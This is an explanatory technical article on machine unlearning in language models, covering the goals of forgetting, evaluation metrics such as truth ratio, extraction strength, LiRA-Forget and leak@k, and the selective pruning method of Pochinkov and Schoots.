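# Selective pruning and prompting as ways to make language models unlearn, and what each can guarantee

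## What unlearning asks of a language model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned something. It grew out of concern over Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Many researchers read that right as covering any model trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Discarding a model built from thousands of people's records because one of them objects would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would cost too much. Unlearning would instead remove only that person's contribution.

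*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how, with language models, "unlearning" also came to mean keeping certain content out of a model's output, regardless of what the model still holds internally. Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, and prompting, which changes what the network reads, are two ways to attempt this with comparatively little computation.

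### Weights, neurons and the prompt

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, which training gradually adjusts until the predictions fit the training text. The weights are arranged in layers. Text enters as lists of numbers, one per token, and each layer transforms the lists and passes them on. Attention layers carry information from one position in the text to another, while feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

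A neuron is one unit inside a layer. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, the paper that introduced selective pruning, write a feed-forward layer as

$$f(z) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,z + b_{in}) + b_{out}$$

where z is the list of numbers that arrives for one token. Each neuron multiplies z by its own input weights, adds a constant, and puts the sum through σ, a function that turns most negative sums into zero or something near it. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. The neuron's output weights then multiply the activation, and the product joins what the layer passes on. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing, and this is the usual state of affairs: in the language model BERT, according to a measurement that Pochinkov and Schoots cite, more than 80% of inputs activate fewer than 10% of the feed-forward neurons. That sparseness is what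 makes it plausible to look for neurons that matter for one kind of text and hardly at all for another.

A language model spreads the traces of a fact over many weights, which also serve other facts. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) stresses that an edit aimed at one piece of information can therefore damage unrelated ones.

The prompt is everything the model reads before it answers, typically an instruction from the operator, sometimes a few worked examples, and then the user's question. Language models can pick up a task from such examples without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use this ability for unlearning by choosing examples that make the model lose the extra confidence it has in something it trained on.

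Changing a model's weights reaches further than changing its input. An edit to the weights affects every later query, whoever sends it, and is present in every copy of the edited file. An altered prompt works only while it is there and leaves the network unchanged, so it hides information without removing it. But Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a change to the weights does not by itself show that the target has gone, since it may only have made the model less likely to produce it. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, accordingly sort methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or to suppress its effect on behaviour, and not by technique.

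### Three goals under one word

Unlearning can mean making a model lose the influence of particular training examples, a fact or whole topic, or a skill. Researchers use the same terms for all three goals, which obscures how different they are. The forget set is the data or examples the model is supposed to lose, so its contents depend on the goal. The retain set is data on which the model's performance should stay the same.

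If the aim is to remove training examples, the forget set is a list of records from the training data. If the aim is to remove a fact or topic, someone has to gather or write texts about it, which may not cover it fully. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers usually turn a request about a person or a book into a request about texts, and that this task is much harder than forgetting isolated passages because the subject is connected to other subjects that the model should still know. If the aim is to remove a skill, the forget set is only a sample of the skill in use. Pochinkov and Schoots say that they depart from the usual meaning of "unlearning". They want to remove ability on a dataset that exemplifies a skill, and their main case is programming, with code from GitHub as the forget set and general text as the retain set.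 It doesn't matter whether the model trained on those particular files.

Removing a training example does not necessarily prevent a model from learning the facts in it. Suppose a woman's home address appears in three training documents: her own post on a neighbourhood forum, a friend's message with directions to a party, and the minutes of a planning meeting. She asks for her post to be deleted, and the company trains a new model without it. This fully meets her request, but the new model can still learn her address from the friend's message and the minutes.

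*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in which Alice tells Bob something about herself in a private conversation. Removing all of Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply, which repeats the information. Removing the whole conversation still leaves a separate one in which Bob passes the information on without Alice present. A person cannot easily list all the text that concerns her, because other people wrote much of it.

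Whether the surviving address counts as a failure depends on the request. The benchmark *DUSK* (2025) counts a fact's survival as correct if the remaining documents still support it. Some facts in its test documents appear in several places and others only once, and a method should delete only those unique to the removed document. This standard is sensible when the request is to remove a document, but it doesn't help a woman who wants her address removed because she doesn't want strangers at her door.

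Deleting all three documents would not be enough either. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which a model can derive from patterns in that data. If one text mentions that Carlos will be at Susan's house on Thursday and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although this appears in no text. They class skills and broad concepts as more complex forms of latent information, but say they cannot tell where a deduction ends and a concept begins. Deleting records directly affects only observed information, and its effect on latent information is hard to predict.

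### The retrained model as a standard

A natural standard for removing a set of training examples, called the forget set, is a model retrained from scratch without them. The forget set cannot have shaped this model's weights, so researchers judge methods that need less computation by how closely their results resemble it. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can end with different weights. Formal definitions of unlearning therefore compare the distributions of models that each procedure would produce, rather than individual models.

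Large language models mostly cannot be tested against this standard, because retraining is generally infeasible and an outside auditor does not have the data, as Qiu and colleagues point out. They use a looser goal instead, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should preserve everything else. Retraining is possible in small experiments, where a researcher who has given an existing model some further training on a few thousand examples can repeat that step with some of them left out.

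Unlearning methods have so far done poorly against the strict standard. Shankar and colleagues, who cover work up to mid-2026, examined methods that follow gradients, estimate the influence of single training examples, or confine the change to selected weights, and found none that yields the equivalent of a retrained model. *Unlearning in LLMs*, a survey from January 2026, reaches the milder conclusion that selective forgetting is possible but most methods trade practicality, completeness and robustness against one another. Bogen and colleagues doubt that technical solutions will improve much soon. None of this proves that a better method cannot exist.

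Retraining without the relevant examples is a poor standard for unlearning a skill, for a more basic reason than cost. Often nobody can say which examples gave the model the skill. Xu and colleagues note that a capability may derive from records that no one has identified. Bogen and colleagues give the example of chemistry. A developer could remove every document about toxic agents but keep an ordinary school curriculum, from which formulas for toxic molecules can still be derived. Removing all of chemistry would also remove a lot of knowledge that nobody objected to. Each choice produces a different retrained model, and the standard doesn't specify which one an unlearning method should imitate. The retrained model may also still have the skill, in which case a method that matched it perfectly would meet the standard without removing the skill.

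For skills, researchers therefore mostly measure how far performance falls on samples of the unwanted skill and how little it falls elsewhere. The boundary problem also affects the choice of samples. Pochinkov and Schoots took their general text from the Pile, a large public collection of which about a tenth is code. They filtered out the part labelled as coming from GitHub, but remark that more thorough filtering would probably have separated the two abilities slightly better.

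### Who wants forgetting, and what the other side can do

A person who asks for erasure may object that a company used her data without consent, or that strangers can obtain her address. Removing her records from training may answer the first objection, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. The second concerns what the model outputs. The law has precedents for treating control of output as sufficient. Bogen and colleagues recount that in 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to keep certain results away from searchers in member states without necessarily deleting the stored information.

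Rights holders usually care about output too. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles, and word-for-word repetition of a passage is plain evidence for a plaintiff. But copyright also covers works that are substantially similar, and deletion gives weak assurance against those. Bogen and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because it learned the figure from people's own photographs.

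A developer may also want to release a model without a dangerous ability, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. The goal is to remove a skill, whether or not anyone has a claim on the training data, and the opponent is someone who will try to recover the skill.

How hard it is to recover the information depends on the user's access to the model. With API access, a user can only send queries and read answers, while the operator can put an instruction before every query and inspect every reply. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) argues that only the outputs matter in this setting, and that a guardrail (an instruction or filter around an unchanged model) could protect the information as effectively as retraining part of the network. The paper assumes a curious user who asks ordinary questions and doesn't try to trick the model, which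 is optimistic when the information concerns weapons. It adds that if the original weights are already public, unlearning for privacy may be pointless because no one can recall the earlier copies.

Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machine without the operator's instruction or any filter, so a prompt offers no protection once the weights are out. A pruned network stays pruned, but whoever obtains it can inspect it and train it further. Shankar and colleagues conclude that suppressing the output may be enough against a user who tries to extract copyrighted text through queries, but that hazardous knowledge calls for forgetting that would hold even against an attacker with the weights. No method they reviewed reliably provides this.

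The available unlearning methods also depend on access to the model. Pruning requires the weights, so a business that uses a model only through an API cannot prune it. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their prompting method for this situation.

### Comparison methods and test collections

The usual alternatives to pruning and prompting are fine-tuning methods, which continue training a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. Gradient ascent reverses the ordinary training objective, changing the weights at each step to make text in the forget set less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers the probability of this text, but it makes smaller updates for an example as its probability falls relative to the original model, so it is less likely to severely damage the model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model to move an inner layer's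 activations towards a fixed random pattern on forget-set text, while keeping them close to their original values on retain-set text.

Gradient ascent on its own tends to damage general ability, so many versions add ordinary training on the retain set. With θ for the weights, one step is

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta_r \nabla L_r(\theta) + \eta_f \nabla L_f(\theta)$$

where the losses L_r and L_f measure how badly the model predicts the retain set and the forget set, ∇ gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and the step sizes η_r and η_f set the balance. A larger η_f forgets harder and puts more of the rest at risk.

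Studies of unlearning often use four test collections, including Who's Harry Potter and TOFU. Who's Harry Potter, which Eldan and Russinovich introduced in 2023, uses 300 questions about the Harry Potter books to test whether a model has lost that topic. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on this data, then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors do not exist, other documents should not reveal anything about them, and retraining a model without the removed authors takes little compute. This also makes TOFU an unusually simple case, since a real person's address may also appear in friends' messages and meeting minutes.

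WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model with a low score might still help someone who supplies part of the missing information in the prompt and asks for help with the rest. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects, measures the knowledge that should remain after unlearning. Xu and colleagues report that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP scores in biology and computer security and largely preserved its MMLU score.

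## How forgetting is tested

The simplest way to test an unlearned model is to ask it questions about the forget set and count the correct answers. The tester only needs to be able to send queries. Multiple-choice questions such as those in WMDP are easy to mark, but free-text answers need a rule for what counts as correct. Many researchers use ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the reference answer's words that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer.

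A low score means only that the model did not give the answer when asked in that particular way. A high score can also mislead, because TOFU's answers are whole sentences in which only a few words carry the fact. One repeats an author's place and date of birth before naming him as Moshe Ben-David, so a model that writes the same sentence with the name Amos Golan gets most of the words right and the fact wrong. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) found that word overlap gives high scores to such wrong answers, and instead used an entailment score, in which a separate language model judges whether a reader of the answer would conclude that the reference answer is true (1) or not (0).

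Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a given text, whether or not it would ever write that text itself. The tester needs the probability of each token, which not every API returns. For an answer a of |a| tokens to a question q,

$$\text{perplexity} = P(a \mid q)^{-1/|a|}$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. If perplexity on the forget set rises after unlearning, the model has become less likely to produce those exact words. But training on one phrasing of an answer gives that phrasing extra probability, and unlearning may remove that extra probability while leaving other phrasings of the same fact as likely as before.

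### Truth ratio and extraction strength

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, the paper that introduced the collection of invented authors, designed the truth ratio to catch this. For each question they had GPT-4 write a paraphrase ã of the correct answer and a set A of five wrong answers in the same format. The truth ratio compares the probabilities that the unlearned model assigns to them:

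$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The exponents correct for answer length. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the paraphrase gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25, so the model still treats the correct answer as much more likely than the wrong ones, even if it never generates that answer. A ratio near 1 means the model treats them as about equally likely.

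A model that never saw the data will not score 1 on every question, because some wrong answers sound more plausible than the right one. Maini and colleagues therefore collect the ratios for the whole forget set and compare their distribution with that of a retrained model, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The logarithm of the p-value is TOFU's "forget quality". A high value means the test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that there is none. The smallest TOFU task has 40 questions in its forget set, few enough for the test to miss a moderate difference. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) adds that the result depends heavily on whether the tester uses the original answer or a paraphrase as the reference.

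*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, uses another version of the truth ratio. It divides the probability of the correct paraphrase by the sum of that probability and the probability of a wrong answer. A higher value means more remaining knowledge, the reverse of the original truth ratio.

Extraction strength measures how little of a text the model must see before it completes the rest exactly. The tester supplies the question x and a growing part of the forgotten answer y, and finds the smallest number of tokens k that is enough:

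$$ES = 1 - \frac{1}{|y|}\,\min\{\,k : f([x, y^{\le k}];\theta) = y^{>k}\,\}$$

Here f is the model's most likely completion and θ is its weights. (Dorna and colleagues write the supplied part as the tokens before k, but the version above includes token k.) A model that needs 5 tokens of a 20-token answer has an extraction strength of 0.75, and one that needs 19 has a strength of 0.05.

The ends of sentences are often predictable, so a model with no memory of the text still scores above zero. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.064 for models retrained without the TOFU forget set, which is the score an unlearned model should match. The test requires the exact forgotten text and an interface that lets the tester begin the model's answer. One changed word breaks the match, so a model that could state the fact in its own words may still score low.

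Dorna and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted. They trained 30 models on TOFU's facts in various formats and 30 on similar material without the facts, then calculated how often each score ranked a model from the first group above one from the second. Chance would give 0.5. The truth ratio reached 0.95, extraction strength 0.92 and ROUGE 0.79. They also compressed or further trained about 400 unlearned models to see whether good results would hold up. On the combined measure, extraction strength came first with 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the truth ratio. These results come from one benchmark and a small model with a billion weights.

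### LiRA-Forget

Membership inference uses a model's outputs to judge whether an example was in the training data. Its simplest versions apply one threshold to every example. But some examples are easy to guess and others are nearly impossible, so a model's confidence in an answer is hard to interpret without knowing how confident it would be if it had never seen the example. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a comparison by Hayes and colleagues, who found that tests without a separate threshold for each example tend to overestimate unlearning.

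Pawelczyk and colleagues built LiRA-Forget to make the comparison example by example. It adapts an existing membership test, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA).

1. The tester draws ten random subsets of the data, some containing the forget set and some not, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on each. These copies are the shadow models.
2. The tester runs the unlearning method on the shadow models that trained on the forget set. The others stand in for retrained models.
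3. For every shadow model, the tester records its confidence in the correct answers to the forget examples.
4. The tester fits one bell curve to the scores of the unlearned models and another to the scores of the models that never saw the examples.
5. Given a model of unknown origin, the tester calculates how likely its scores are under each curve and divides one likelihood by the other.

In symbols, with ℓ for the model's loss on an example (x, y) in the forget set S_f,

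$$\hat\Lambda = \frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in S_f} p_U\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in S_f} p_R\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}$$

where p_U is the density of losses among unlearned models and p_R the density among retrained ones. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the tester declares the model unlearned. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman-Pearson lemma, says that no other test does better at a given rate of false alarms, provided the two densities are correct.

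The false positive rate is the share of retrained models that the tester wrongly declares unlearned, and the true positive rate is the share of unlearned models that it correctly recognises. If unlearning worked perfectly, the two rates would be equal at every threshold, because the tester could not tell the models apart. If the tester instead recognises 30% of the unlearned models at a false positive rate of 1%, the method has left a trace in many cases, even if the test does little better than guessing on average. The two rates can also give a lower bound on epsilon, the measure of distance from a retrained model in formal guarantees.

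LiRA-Forget detects excessive forgetting as well as leftover memory, since a model with unnaturally low confidence also differs from a retrained one. Its weak point is that it uses only ten shadow models. If half of them were trained on a given forget set, each bell curve is fitted to five models, so conclusions about very low false positive rates depend on the curve's assumed shape. The test also measures only the loss on the original examples, so a method can pass while the model still responds to a paraphrase. Pawelczyk and colleagues used it on forget sets of 1 to 20 examples, where their prompting method did about as well as gradient ascent or better.

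The test, like retraining itself, is practical only in small fine-tuning experiments. Dorna and colleagues note that other membership tests often need a retrained model too, or a perfectly matched set of unseen examples.

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks record a single answer to each question. They obtain it by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. Deployed chatbots usually draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a user may receive an answer that never appears in the benchmark. If each sampled answer leaks the forgotten fact with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in k samples is

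$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each sample has a probability p = 0.01 of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in k = 100 independent samples is about 0.63. A leak often depends on one token. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that once the model happens to sample the first sensitive token, its confidence in the rest of the sensitive passage rises sharply.

Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. To estimate it, they draw n = 200 answers to each question. When the score is simply yes or no and c of the n answers leak, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k answers that include at least one leak:

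$$\widehat{\text{leak@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

They applied it to a one-billion-weight Llama model that had trained on TOFU, with the entailment score and no restriction on sampling. The results included these:

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
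| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE with gradient ascent | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

With 128 attempts, NPO scores 0.745, but the retrained model scores 0.622 because a model can guess a lot in that many attempts. NPO's excess over the retrained model is therefore a better measure of failed forgetting than its raw score. This excess grows from 0.037 with one answer to 0.123 with 128, so repeated sampling reveals incomplete forgetting that a single answer mostly misses.

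Another example comes from MUSE-News, a test collection of news articles, and asks for the new number of bus route 666 to Hel in Poland. The NPO model's most likely answer was a fragment about debris, but at least one of 64 samples contained the correct number, 669. The model retrained without the article also produced 669 in one of its 64 samples. If every correct answer counted as surviving memory, both models would be judged to remember the article.

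Leakage also depends on the operator's sampling settings. Top-p sampling restricts each choice to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. When Reisizadeh and colleagues set p to 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant however many answers they drew, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. An operator could therefore reduce leakage without changing the network, but someone who has the weights can choose other settings.

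Testers need the leak rate for each question because the average rate does not determine the risk over many samples. For example, two forget sets of 100 questions can both have an average leak rate of 1%, with every question in the first set leaking in 1% of answers, while one question in the second always leaks and the rest never do. After 100 answers per question, about 63 questions in the first set will have leaked at least once, compared with one in the second.

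They also need a lot of samples. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, calculate an upper limit on the leak rate for a given prompt that holds with a chosen confidence. If n answers contain no leak, the limit at 95% confidence is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 300 clean answers, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 1%. That is reassuring for a user who asks once, but if the true rate were that high, someone who asked 100 times would probably succeed. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean answers. For scores that allow partial leaks, Scholten and colleagues use a more general inequality, which gives a limit of about 7% after 300 clean answers. Each limit applies to one prompt under one set of sampling settings and assumes that the scorer recognises every leak.

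### When a good score misleads

Many scoring rules count a refusal as forgetting because it keeps the fact out of the output. Thaker and colleagues scored refusals this way when they tested filters on TOFU. They concede that their filters would fail a statistical comparison with a retrained model, but argue that an ordinary user has no retrained model to compare with.

That argument is reasonable if the goal is to control output, but not if the model should behave as though it had never seen the data. Asked about Moshe Ben-David, the retrained model in Reisizadeh and colleagues' example confidently gave the wrong name, Amos Golan, because nothing in its training marked the question as one to refuse. A model that answers questions about most people but refuses for a few reveals whose records someone wanted removed. The woman who wanted her address removed might accept this, but a refusal is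 no evidence that the address is no longer in the network.

A chance-level score can be misleading in another way. On WMDP's four-option biology questions, Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO got 26% right no matter how many times they sampled. When they added a fifth option, an apology for not knowing the answer, the model chose it over 90% of the time. When they removed the options, it wrote gibberish. Unlearning had damaged the model's ability to answer, so its score was a poor measure of what it still knew.

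Accuracy well below chance is evidence of remaining knowledge. Someone who guesses on 400 four-option questions will get about 100 right. If an unlearned model gets only 20, luck is not a plausible explanation, and the model must be using information about the correct option to avoid it. The tester should first check that the model is choosing among the four options, since a model that writes nonsense would also score below chance. A tester who can see the probabilities could then look for the option that the model avoids most.

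Memory scores below those of a retrained model are also suspect. Dorna and colleagues combined four measures of memory into a forgetting score, where a higher score means that less remains. Gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set scored 0.97, while the retrained model scored 0.31. On their privacy score, which uses membership tests, the same method scored 0.003 and the retrained model 1.00. The method had removed so much that the model no longer behaved like one that had never seen the data.

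RULE, in the table above, may be a further case. This method, proposed by Reisizadeh and colleagues, samples the model repeatedly during unlearning, collects the answers that leak and trains the model against them. The resulting model rarely produces even the lucky guesses that a retrained model makes. That suits a developer who only wants to keep the facts out of the output, but the network may still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones and have merely learned to avoid the correct ones.

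### Other wordings, inner layers and further training

Changing the question is an easy way to look for knowledge that a benchmark missed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which unlearned models revealed forgotten information after researchers rephrased the questions or translated them into other languages. Dorna and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who in some cases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold by paraphrasing. TOFU reuses the questions from training, so Dorna and colleagues replaced them with paraphrases in their tests. They also tried starting the model's reply with a phrase that leads into an answer, to make a refusal less likely.

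A tester can try all these variations with queries alone, except the last, which requires control over the start of the reply. A model that passes may still fail on variations the tester didn't try. Multiple-choice tests can also miss hazardous knowledge, because a model may pick the wrong option but reveal hazardous information in its explanation. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore also had another language model grade free-form answers to the WMDP questions.

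A tester with access to the weights can look for a fact in the model's inner layers. The logit lens applies the network's final step directly to an inner layer's activations, which turns them into probabilities for the next token. If the correct name ranks high in a middle layer and low at the end, later layers are suppressing something that the network still computes. Patil and colleagues used this approach to extract unlearned information, according to Scholten and colleagues. But when Dorna and colleagues probed inner representations, they got low scores on every measure and no clear trend, so a tester who finds nothing may just have a poor probe.

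Relearning tests go further by changing the model. The tester gives the unlearned model some additional training and checks whether the forgotten material returns. Chen and colleagues use three kinds of training text: the retain set, the forget set, and a mixture of both. If the material returns after training on text that does not contain it, as often happens, it must have survived in the weights in some form. If the tester trains on the forget set itself, any model will learn it, and the informative quantity is speed. Dorna and colleagues calculate

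$$r = \frac{m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{ret}}^{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{after}} - m_{\text{unl}}^{\text{before}}}$$

where m is a score such as extraction strength, for the retrained model (ret) and the unlearned model (unl). If the same training raises the retrained model's score by 0.02 and the unlearned model's by 0.10, then r is 0.2, which suggests that the unlearned model was recovering old knowledge and not acquiring it afresh.

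Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through training and then decline, so they compare training texts over the same number of steps and report the highest value. A pass shows that those texts did not bring the material back within that many steps, but a different text might still do so. For a prompt or filter around an unchanged model, the equivalent test is much simpler, because the tester only has to remove the prompt or filter and ask again.

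Maini and colleagues cite a result by Thudi and colleagues that in some circumstances no audit can establish unlearning, even with a complete record of the training run. Testers can still rule out particular failures, but which ones they can rule out depends on their access. According to Shankar and colleagues, most published evaluations assume an opponent who can only send queries. That assumption excludes the most demanding tests described below.

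| Test | Access to the model | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or word overlap | Queries | Questions and correct answers |
| Rephrased or translated questions | Queries | New versions of the questions |
| Repeated sampling | Many queries per question | A reliable scorer; a retrained model as baseline |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | The forgotten text |
| Truth ratio | Token probabilities for supplied answers | A paraphrase and wrong answers; a retrained model for forget quality |
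| Extraction strength | Completions of a supplied beginning | The exact forgotten text |
| LiRA-Forget | Confidence scores, and the means to train and unlearn copies | Training data and about ten shadow models |
| Reading inner layers | Weights | Correct answers; ideally a retrained model as a control |
| Relearning | Weights, or a service that allows fine-tuning | Text for further training; a retrained model to compare speed |

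## Selective pruning of neurons

Selective pruning deletes the neurons in a language model that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. Engineers usually prune a network to make it smaller or cheaper to run, so they remove the parts that affect its performance least. Pochinkov and Schoots instead wanted to impair one skill while preserving the others. They first presented the method in *Dissecting Large Language Models*, at a 2023 workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

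The method requires no further training, only running the model on two samples of text, recording the activations and setting some weights to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their main experiments on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. They cite estimates by Jia and colleagues that several other unlearning methods need between 2% and 9% as much computation as retraining, which is still a lot for a large language model.

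They also wanted to know whether a language model keeps different skills in different parts, which is why they deleted whole neurons and not single weights. If deleting some neurons ruins the model's ability to program but barely affects its English, the network is to that extent modular.

### Four measures of importance

Because most feed-forward neurons are inactive on most tokens, Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a default that carries no information, and they measure a neuron's importance for a dataset by how its activations depart from that default. For a neuron with activation z_d at token d, and a dataset D of N tokens with mean activation z̄, they define four measures:

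$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z_d > 0\}}{N} \qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} |z_d|$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} z_d^2} \qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d} (z_d-\bar z)^2}$$

The first is how often the activation is positive. The second is the mean absolute activation, and the third is the root mean square, which gives large activations more weight. The fourth is the standard deviation, which measures how much the activation varies around its average.

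Suppose one neuron has an activation of 1 on a tenth of the tokens and 0 on the rest, while another has 0.1 on every token. Both have a mean absolute activation of 0.1. By frequency, the second neuron is ten times as important (1 against 0.1), but by root mean square, the first is about three times as important (0.32 against 0.1). By standard deviation, the second has no importance, because an activation that never changes gives later layers no information about the text.

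*LLM Modularity*, Pochinkov's earlier report on the method, used frequency for feed-forward neurons. Frequency makes little sense for attention neurons because no function sets their negative values to zero, so a positive activation has no special meaning. The later paper mostly uses the mean absolute activation because it worked most reliably for both kinds of neuron.

Pochinkov and Schoots made that choice by trial and error. When they reversed the task, removing general text and keeping code, the mean absolute activation was no longer the best measure for feed-forward neurons, and some measures for attention neurons did worse than deleting neurons at random. They also considered the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. But it takes a lot of computation, and a large divergence does not show which dataset makes a neuron's activation vary more.

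### The score

A neuron's score is its importance on the forget set divided by its importance on the retain set, plus a small constant ε that prevents division by zero:

$$\text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \varepsilon}$$

Here is an example with three invented neurons and a constant of 0.01. The forget set is code and the retain set is general text.

| Neuron | Mean absolute activation on code | Mean absolute activation on general text | Score |
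|---|---|---|---|
| A, active mainly on code | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 / 0.11 ≈ 8.2 |
| B, active on both | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 / 0.46 ≈ 1.1 |
| C, nearly silent | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 / 0.011 ≈ 1.8 |

Neuron A is pruned first, as it should be. But C ranks above B, even though B's average activation on code is 25 times C's, because the score measures how selective a neuron is, not how much it contributes. Keeping B is reasonable, since deleting it would probably hurt performance on general text almost as much as on code. Deleting C is harmless but may achieve little, and it uses up part of that step's pruning quota.

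Although the constant is small, it changes which neuron is pruned first. Without it, the nearly silent neuron C would score 20 and A would score 9, so C would be pruned first. C scores higher than A whenever the constant is below about 0.00125, and B scores higher than C when it is above about 0.018.

A neuron's score can also change when the network's outputs don't. The OPT models in these experiments use the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Multiplying C's input weights and bias by 100 and dividing its output weights by 100 would therefore leave the network's outputs the same. But C's mean activations would become 2 and 0.1, and its score would rise to about 18, the highest of the three. The formula ignores output weights, so the constant lowers the score of a neuron with small activations even if large output weights amplify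 them later.

### The pruning loop

Pochinkov and Schoots apply the score repeatedly:

1. Run the model on samples of the forget set and the retain set, and calculate each neuron's importance on both.
2. Calculate the scores and rank the neurons.
3. Set to zero the weights of the highest-ranking 2%.
4. Test the pruned model on both kinds of text, then return to step 1 and measure the activations again.

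(The printed pseudocode swaps the forget and retain labels in its first two lines, so anyone who wants to implement the method should follow the written definition of the score.)

The researchers used samples of 100,000 token predictions, which *LLM Modularity* puts at roughly 100 texts. The program updates each neuron's average as it runs, so it doesn't have to store the activations. They tried samples from a thousand to a million predictions, and larger ones made the pruning more precise but proportionally slower.

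Each round includes new measurements because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part. Pochinkov and Schoots compared the loop with a single large cut based on the original activations. The single cut did slightly better at first, by about as much as chance could explain. With larger single cuts, accuracy on code sometimes rose unexpectedly as they deleted more neurons.

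The loop needs a rule for when to stop. The paper's analysis continued until no feed-forward neurons were left, which took 50 steps of 2% each, to follow the whole decline in accuracy. Someone who wanted to use the model would have to stop much earlier, for instance once accuracy had fallen by a set maximum on the retain set or by a set minimum on the forget set. The method gives no basis for choosing one stopping point over another.

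### Which weights become zero

In a feed-forward layer, a neuron's input weights form one row of the matrix W_in, its bias is one entry of b_in, and its output weights form one column of W_out. Pruning the neuron sets all of these to zero. The layer's output bias, b_out, isn't specific to any one neuron, so pruning leaves it unchanged.

Attention layers have a different structure. Each contains several heads, and a head builds its result for one position in the text by averaging information from other positions. With x_j for the list of numbers at position j, the head computes

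$$v_j = W_v x_j + b_v \qquad z_t = \sum_j A_{tj}\, v_j$$

where A_tj is the share of position t's average that comes from position j. Another matrix, W_o, then converts z_t into the form that the rest of the network uses. Pochinkov and Schoots call the entries of v_j "value" neurons and the entries of z_t "pre-out" neurons, and they mostly work with the latter. To delete pre-out neuron i, they set to zero row i of W_v, entry i of b_v and column i of W_o. They got nearly identical results when they used the value neurons to decide what to delete.

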